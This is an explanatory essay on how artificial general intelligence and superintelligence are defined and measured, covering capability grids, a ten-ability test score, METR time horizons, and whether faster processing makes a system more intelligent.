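# Human-level AI, superintelligence, and whether faster processing means higher intelligence

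## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. Writers commonly sort these systems, real and hypothetical, into tiers, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does. *Narrow AI*, such as a chess program, performs well on one task or a limited family of tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) would be far more capable than humans across nearly all of them.

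People often make two claims about the upper tiers. One is that AGI will be roughly human-level and ASI far above it. The other is that machines will reach those tiers because they process information faster than brains do, and faster processing makes a mind more intelligent. Each claim combines several statements, and evidence that settles one may not bear on the others.

### Definition and forecast

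The claim that AGI will be roughly human-level is largely true by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Under that usage, a machine that fell well short of the median human would not count as AGI, so the claim does not help predict whether any particular machine will reach human level.

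Saying that such machines will exist is a forecast. It has three parts: somebody will build AGI, this will happen by a certain date, and machines will then go far beyond human ability. Some of these parts could be true and others false. AGI might be possible but take a century to build, or it might arrive next year and then improve very little.

In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defined superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain. This definition doesn't depend on his views about the future. He thought nobody could know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, but he predicted that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably be much quicker than the step up to human level.

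*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also gives a definition first. It follows the mathematician I. J. Good in defining a superintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. This definition doesn't show that people could build such a machine, and the paper argues separately that they could if AGI is possible. If AGI were possible but superintelligence were not, the general intelligence of machines would have to level out at about where human intelligence happens to be, and even the most optimized algorithms could not surpass Einstein. The paper offers this consequence as a reason to doubt that AGI could be possible without superintelligence also being possible.

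The word "largely" above allows for two complications. First, authors disagree about which humans and which tasks set the standard, and *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) denies that AGI is the same as human-level AI, arguing that humans are not fully general themselves. Second, a machine can meet the standard without resembling a person. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are but lack breadth. This is a forecast about the machine's strengths, which the definition does not specify.

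### Three versions of the speed claim

The speed claim usually starts by comparing hardware. Bostrom called faster processing the most obvious advantage of machines and wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) puts microprocessors at a million to a billion times the speed of human neurons, and infers that AIs could "think" at least a million times faster than people, all else being equal. Neither comparison settles how speed relates to intelligence, and a person who says that faster processing means higher intelligence might mean at least three things.

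According to the *identity version*, "more intelligent" just means "processes information faster." A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers before a person has finished writing them down. On this view, the calculator is therefore more intelligent than the person, at least at arithmetic, regardless of whether it understands multiplication or what else it can do.

According to the *causal version*, speed and intelligence are different things, but increasing a system's speed makes it more intelligent, so that it can solve kinds of problems it could not solve before. For example, a slow chess program that works by searching through sequences of moves and replies might search four moves deep in one minute and miss a forced checkmate that takes six. If it runs for eight hours, it finds the mate. A processor 480 times as fast would do the same work in one minute, so for this program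 extra speed and extra time have the same effect.

In the causal version, "could not" can mean either "could not in the time allowed" or "could not ever". The slow program could not find the mate in a minute, though it could in a night. There may be other problems that a given system could not solve however long it ran. Anyone who asserts the causal version has to say which of these cases it covers.

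According to the *multiplier version*, a system that is already generally capable gets more done per hour if it runs faster. An accounting office that adds a night staff as good as its day staff finishes twice as many tax returns a week, each of which the day staff could have done. An AI that could already do an accountant's work would likewise finish two days' work in one if it ran at double speed. The multiplier version assumes this ability and does not explain where it came from.

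A person can accept the multiplier version and reject the other two. Bostrom's essay lists better computational architectures and better learning algorithms as separate, "qualitative" advantages of machines and suggests that these may matter more than processing power, so it does not equate speed with intelligence.

Some descriptions of ASI also include speed, which makes the two claims easy to confuse. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence by its capabilities, then adds that it would probably also be much faster and cheaper. Genewein and colleagues add that their ASI would finish the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If an author includes speed in the definition, then "superintelligence is fast" is true by definition and gives no evidence that speed produces superintelligence.

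### Speed, delay and volume of work

*Processing speed* is the number of information-processing steps a system completes per unit of time. For computers, the usual unit is *operations per second*, where an operation is an elementary step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI researchers mostly count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are arithmetic operations on numbers that can have a fractional part.

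The time a job takes also depends on how much of the work can be done at the same time. Suppose a calculation needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations and a chip performs 10<sup>12</sup> of them per second. The chip needs a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the calculation splits into independent pieces, a thousand identical chips can work on them simultaneously, or in *parallel*, and finish in one second. If every step needs the result of the step before, the work is *serial*, and the job still takes 17 minutes however many chips are added. Most real jobs are a mixture of the two. Genewein and colleagues list two ways of using more computing power to speed up an AI's internal processing: running the sequence of steps faster, or doing more steps in parallel.

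The same distinction applies to the word "fast", which can mean low *latency* or high *throughput*. Latency is the delay before an answer arrives, and throughput is the amount of work finished per hour. A bakery with one oven that bakes one loaf in 40 minutes has a latency of 40 minutes and a throughput of 1.5 loaves an hour. With ten such ovens, the throughput rises to 15 loaves an hour, but a customer who wants a fresh loaf still waits 40 minutes.

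METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this difference to decide what counts as a long task. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

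A system can also finish a task sooner by taking fewer steps. METR reports that AI agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps) are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. This is partly because they write code faster, but a large part of the reason is that they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. Measuring completion time alone cannot separate these two causes.

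### Training, inference and compute

A present-day AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* is the phase in which an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers, over a huge number of examples or practice attempts, until the outputs are good. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are often words or fragments of words. A model usually writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it, so a single answer is partly serial work even when a data centre is producing thousands of answers in parallel. Models read much faster than they write, and Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books within seconds.

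Many models also write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. This is *inference-time computation*, and it takes time and costs money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of its November 2026 models, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for Astra, the larger model. At that rate, 50,000 output tokens cost two dollars.

*Compute* can mean the total number of operations used for something, such as a training run, or the hardware available to perform them. A company can double its compute without faster chips, by buying twice as many or running the same ones for twice as long. Genewein and colleagues use the term *effective compute*, which also counts improvements in algorithms. They estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the computation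 needed for a given result to about a third each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year, warning that each factor is uncertain. The two larger factors, spending and algorithms, can raise effective compute without making any chip faster.

### What AI systems can do as of December 2026

The best-known measure for AI agents is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then works out the task length at which a given AI succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work, though readers often mistake it for the time the AI spends working.

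By that measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could manage tasks that take a programmer 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR extended its test in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress in mathematics has been more dramatic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in September the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the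 prime numbers that had been open since 1859. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how specialists certified the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof within a day. Everyday research work goes less smoothly. OpenAI's internal figures, in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, show agents completing 46% of such tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies a stricter standard of 80% reliability and puts the manageable task length at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI. The stricter standard explains some of the gap between these figures and METR's, as does METR's use of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's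 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability and its staff found none of the designs useful.

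## Narrow, general and human-level AI: breadth and level defined

### Where the labels come from

The oldest of these labels is "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's 1980 name for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) quote his passage in the survey of definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Searle used "weak AI" for programs that help researchers test ideas about minds without being minds themselves. His distinction had little to do with capability, so a very limited machine that understood something could be strong AI even though a machine that beat every human at every task might only be weak AI.

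The meanings of these terms soon changed. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that by 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson was using "strong AI" to mean human-level ability. Many writers also treat "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as the same thing, which TechTalks criticizes as a confusion in *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022).

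*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could use general knowledge in operations that would otherwise need a person. Speed was part of this first definition, though most later authors dropped it. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book's definition required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built.

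The division of AI into narrow, general and super seems to come more from popular writing than from research papers. A TechTalks column gives Tim Urban's 2015 essay on the blog *Wait But Why* as an example, and the columnist had also seen many corporate and government presentations open with the three categories. The columnist rejects all three, partly on the assumption that AGI and ASI will never exist, which is a forecast and not a fault in the definitions. The columnist's better objection is that the categories suggest a continuum, as if a developer started with narrow AI and eventually arrived at superintelligence.

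### Breadth and level

"Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can do, while "super" describes how well it does them. A scale that runs from narrow to general to super therefore mixes breadth with level.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate level from breadth in a grid. The rows show *performance*, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and the columns show *generality*, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

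| Level of performance | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through a computer |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
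| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None; this cell is ASI |

From the Competent level upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI has to reach the median of such people on most cognitive tasks, and may far exceed it on some. Morris and colleagues placed the language models of September 2023 at Emerging because those models were competent at short essays and simple code but weak at mathematics and at getting facts right. Mathematics, at least, is no longer a weakness of language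 models.

Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most" in the grid. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are not good at everything either, and they propose no test. They are clearer that AGI depends on what a system can do, not how it does it, which sets aside Searle's question of whether the system understands. A system need not have a body or be in commercial use, but it does need some ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help.

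Two columns are also too few to separate a program that plays only Go from one that drives a car through a city. Both count as narrow, though driving takes many more skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle varied and complex tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a finer scale for generality, from G.0 to G.5. A G.1 system has mastered one task, such as a single game. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several domains that require different mental abilities, G.4 most human cognitive domains, and G.5 all of them.

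On this scale, AlphaGo is rated G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated G.3, although Claude could use tools and carry out longer and more complicated plans. A model can therefore become much more capable without becoming more general. Most definitions of AGI fall at G.4 or G.5, and the difference between "the majority" and "all" accounts for much of the disagreement about whether anyone has built AGI.

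### Which humans, and which tasks

To call a machine "human-level", one has to choose which people to compare it with and on which tasks. Genewein and colleagues compare it with the median human on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues define the group more precisely, as a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They give these adults the same tasks as the machine, under the same conditions, and report the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms.

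Beating the median adult at a task can be much easier than beating the median adult who is skilled at it. For example, most of the world's adults cannot translate Portuguese into English, so even a poor translation program easily beats the median adult. Among people who know both languages, the same program might rank near the bottom. If AGI means beating the median adult at most tasks that require training, the bar is low, because the median adult has had no training in any given specialty.

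In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their standard covers abilities that educated people commonly have, not the combined expertise of all educated people, so a machine could meet it without being able to draft a patent or remove an appendix. They call this human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and warn that their measure does not directly predict how much work machines will take over.

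The Expert row of the grid sets a harder test, the 90th percentile of people who have the skill. OpenAI's charter instead changes which tasks count, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues think this corresponds to their Exceptional level. The charter's definition is convenient, but it omits abilities that nobody pays for directly and doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned similar sums without being intelligent.

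At the most demanding end, *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records a definition under which an AGI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Expert surveys often ask about something similar called high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that met either standard would be close to what most authors call superintelligence, so saying that AGI will be "roughly human-level" contradicts such a definition.

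These tests cannot be ranked by strictness. A system might do most office work profitably and still fail an ordinary adult's memory test, or pass every test of basic ability and lack the specialist knowledge that employers pay for. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that such proposals measure different quantities and are not rival estimates of the same one. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" also leaves out the conditions, such as whether the human has an hour or a week and whether they can use a library.

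### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most fully worked-out test. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities, weight them equally, and adapt for AI the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people.

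Mathematics, for example, is worth ten points, with two each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. On-the-spot reasoning, also worth ten, includes two points for working out what other people know or believe and one for adaptation. In an adaptation test, the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. A system that gets all 100 points is an AGI.

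| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
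| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than its predecessor, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored anything for storing new information, such as recalling a film the user showed it last weekend or applying a correction the user made a few days ago. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers often hide this weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text at the start of each session, to make up for what it cannot remember. They think this becomes expensive and eventually fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

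The scores depend on several choices. Graders work from task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions, so two careful graders could reach different totals. The examples are in English. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of many possible choices.

Using tests made for people is also a problem. People's abilities tend to go together, so a fairly short test reveals a lot about abilities it doesn't measure. Somebody who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The reasons for trusting a short test of a person may therefore not apply to a machine, and Morris and colleagues warn that many such tests may not be valid for computers until somebody has checked them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow abilities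 separately, but they still have to assume that ten human abilities are the right ones to test.

They scored only these two models, so 57% does not show where the models of late 2026 stand. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, mainly because of problems with memory, false statements and visual reasoning. The test measures how much of an educated adult's range a machine covers, but not how far it goes beyond that range, so some of the most striking progress since then could not raise the total. GPT-5 already had ten points out of ten for mathematics, and a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject than one that could pass a calculus exam.

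### What an average hides

A system could score a total of 57 by being mediocre at everything, or by being very good at half the list and very poor at the rest. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati argues that in people and in machinery, a weak part often limits the whole, as poor working memory limits reasoning.

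His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, the average is

*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. Suppose a system is scored on two abilities and gets 100 and 25. Its ordinary average is 62.5. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, it gets 50, and at *p* = −1, the harmonic mean, it gets 40. Fourati averages the results over every *p* between −1 and 1 to get the system's coherence score.

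GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point above the published total. The average falls to 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 16% at *p* = 0, and it is practically zero when *p* is clearly negative. Most of this drop is due to one ability, memory storage. At *p* = 0 the average is a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the 16% figure depends on the number chosen.

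The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice, but it still falls sharply when one ability is missing. By the same formula, a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score a little under 40%, although its ordinary average would be 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already written that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

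The two sides agree about GPT-5's profile but disagree about how far one ability can stand in for another. That depends on the job, so no single formula can be right for every job. A model without lasting memory can work on a self-contained proof almost unhindered, and it can keep notes in a file, but it would do badly as a manager who has to learn over months which colleagues are reliable.

Other researchers avoid averaging across abilities. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result in each family of abilities, and the system reaches a level only if every family passes a threshold. Burnell and colleagues use a profile of ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They expect a system below the median in even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks. They measure response speed separately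 from the ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

### Three hard cases

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task. The three-step ladder has no place for a system that is both superhuman and narrow. On the ten-ability test, AlphaFold would presumably score close to zero, since it cannot read a paragraph or hold a conversation. That score would correctly reflect its narrowness but would not indicate its scientific value.

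Section 1 described a chess program that finds a longer checkmate when it runs on a faster processor. The extra speed moves the program down the narrow column of the grid, from competent towards superhuman. It does not move the program into the general column, because an engine that searches a thousand times as many positions is still searching only chess positions. Deep Blue and Stockfish both play only chess, so they differ in level but not in breadth.

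On the ten-ability test, GPT-5 looked roughly like a model that excels at mathematics but forgets everything when a session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that such a model is not an AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, whether it is one depends on how much paid work it can do with the help of notes. For Morris and colleagues, it depends on what counts as learning a new task, since the model can pick up a skill from examples in the conversation and use it for an hour. People with severe amnesia have a similar limitation, and many of them cannot hold a job, but few would deny that they have general intelligence. Those who say the model is not an AGI may need to explain why memory loss matters more in a machine.

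### Are people general?

All these tests use human beings as the standard of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, think this is a mistake, as *Human ≠ AGI* had argued in 2020. In their view, people are specialists in what their ancestors needed for survival, and their blind spots keep them from noticing this. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is superb compared with other people, but he and every other human are poor at chess compared with a program that is not especially hard to write.

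*Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* is a proposed replacement for AGI. It means an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also acquire useful skills that humans lack. It need not do all these things from the start. The measure is how quickly it adapts to new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, the idea behind the Legg-Hutter measure, would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

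Both points can be true, because one is about what a brain could do without limits and the other is about what it does within them. Most people who call humans general are probably making a more modest claim than either, that an ordinary person can learn to cook, keep accounts, raise children and argue in court. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people have this range but object to calling it "general". Their objection does not affect a test like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares machines with educated adults and would work equally well under another name.

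They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem averages over all mathematically possible problems, most of which contain no pattern to learn, so it sets no clear limit on how broad a learner can be across the problems that actually come up. Their own definition also has a gap much like that of "most tasks" in the grid, because someone has to decide what counts as "anything important".

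An earlier source of this emphasis on learning is the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. He meant how efficiently a system turns experience into skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it already knew and how unfamiliar the tasks are. If two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million, they would score equally on a performance test, but the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

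Whether faster processing makes a system more intelligent therefore depends on how "speed of adaptation" is measured. If it means hours on the clock, as Goldfeder and colleagues suggest when they write of the time it takes to learn a new task, a faster processor makes a system more intelligent almost by definition. On fast enough hardware, the program that needs ten million games could play them overnight and finish before its rival. If the measure is the amount of experience needed, as in Chollet's definition, faster hardware makes no difference, because the program still needs ten million games.

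Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles, ask the solver to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, though under different conditions from the competition. This is strong evidence of skill on novel puzzles, but it does not establish how efficiently the model learned, because the score does not measure how much related practice the model had in training.

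Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that a stage is missing between narrow and general AI. He defines an adaptive system as one that performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks without any *hyperparameters* that a human has to set. Hyperparameters are the choices engineers make before or around training, such as the size of a network or how strongly each example changes it. Kriuk grants that large models cover an enormous range of tasks, but says that they cannot rebuild themselves to suit a problem and that engineers still make hundreds of decisions for them. He does not claim that any system without hyperparameters exists yet.

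Kriuk reasonably points out that a broad system may depend heavily on the people who tune it. But this dependence looks more like a third dimension than a stage between narrow and general, because a system could become broader while depending on engineers just as much. His standard is also very strict, since it counts the choice of a prompt as a hyperparameter. By that rule, an employee who works better from a carefully worded brief would fall short too. The "broad" column and the middle grades of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are a simpler way to describe systems between narrow and general.

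### Has AGI already arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Erika Johnson describes their argument in an article for the university. The four academics define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They don't require a machine to know everything or master every task, because no person does. They don't require a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and they allow occasional false statements, since people have false memories.

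They assess evidence in tiers, as people informally do when judging one another. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they can cite an experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because hardly any human achieves it. They judged that current language models had passed the conversational and expert tiers. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later in the year and belongs to the highest tier, if anything does.

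The argument is strongest against people who demand more of machines than of human beings, but the evidence it selects is weaker. Morris and colleagues think the imitation test mostly shows how easy people are to fool, and olympiads and doctoral problems are the kind of work these models do best. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar argument in 2023, that language models were already AGIs because of their range. Morris and colleagues replied that range must come with reliable performance. Models have become much better since then, but passing difficult exams does not show that a system can do the easy things that examiners take for granted, such as remembering last week's conversation.

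Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a version of the claim under several families of definitions. In this version, current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based purely on task performance but failed under the levels grid, the ten-ability test and Chollet's definition. Under the economic definition, he could not reach a verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so another assessor might disagree on particular cases, and newer models might pass where those failed. But the results explain how two people can accept the same facts about a model and disagree about whether it is an AGI.

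According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models, and each company tends to build its own product's strengths into its definition. The paper reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI because Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's best engineers. Excellent coding is evidence of a high level in one domain, but a claim about general intelligence needs evidence from other domains as well.

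*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the opposite extreme, arguing that AGI is impossible because building it would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also argues that recent audits of testing methods have seriously undermined the rising test scores cited as evidence of progress. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the more limited point that better benchmark scores are not evidence of general intelligence if the benchmarks leave out some of what it requires. Objections to benchmarks apply less to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no known answer for a model to memorize and a computer checked every step. The proof shows an extraordinary level of performance in mathematics but provides little evidence of breadth.

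## Superintelligence: how far above humans, and in what respect

### Good's definition and Bostrom's

While a definition of AGI sets a level for machines to reach, a definition of superintelligence has to specify how far they must surpass humans, and whether the comparison is with ordinary adults, the best person in each field, or whole organizations.

Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Such a machine would have to be much better than the best person in each field, including the best physicist and the best novelist, but it would not have to outperform a whole physics department.

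Good then pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition implies the superior design ability but not the explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* follows Bostrom in making the growth of a system's intelligence depend on the effort that goes into improving it and how readily it responds. If the response weakens faster than the effort grows, progress slows.

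Good's definition does not include speed. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his remark that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have the advantage in imagination. So he thought a machine could calculate much faster than a person and still lack something important.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, relaxed Good's "all" to "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition most people now quote: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with an imaginary machine that beats people in 17 out of 20 domains. It uses "savant" for a narrow system that greatly exceeds people, such as a pocket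 calculator.

Changing "all" to "virtually all" makes the definition more realistic but weakens Good's argument. If AI design were one of the three domains where the machine fell short, the machine would still be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, but it could not start an intelligence explosion in the way Good described.

Bostrom's 1998 essay also excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they are much worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

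### DeepMind's higher bar

Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for ASI above the abilities of whole organizations. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It would do this on virtually every kind of task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of skilled work, while the ASI would have about one year.

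One reason for defining superintelligence as outperforming even the largest useful crowd of people is that machines can be copied. A single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so it is hard to say whether comparing it with a person means comparing two individuals or a crowd with an individual. A machine that meets the higher bar is superintelligent either way.

The 2010 date fixes the standard that an ASI has to exceed. Without it, "better than humans" would become a higher standard over time, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Experts with only ten years and the technology of 2010 presumably could not do that.

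Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is an ASI if help from a large group of people does not improve its performance. They rejected this test, which might set an even higher bar. The test also makes it easy to forget that people would still have to direct an ASI towards results they find worthwhile.

Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human, which leaves an enormous gap between it and their ASI. A machine that matched human experts in every field would fall in this gap, though they accept that it would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence. Good's ultraintelligent machine could fall there too, since it has to surpass only individuals. Two people who forecast "superintelligence" may therefore be predicting very different events.

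The Riemann hypothesis shows how uneven progress through this space can be. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, so on that one problem Claude, with Alpöge's guidance, may have done better than 20,000 experts would have in ten years. But nobody ever organized 20,000 experts to try. This is a general weakness of the definition, because for most tasks a judge would have to guess what the hypothetical group could achieve.

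### The Legg-Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues accept rough boundaries because they think of intelligence as a continuous scale. They take the scale from two members of their team, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the pair compared many psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then expressed mathematically.

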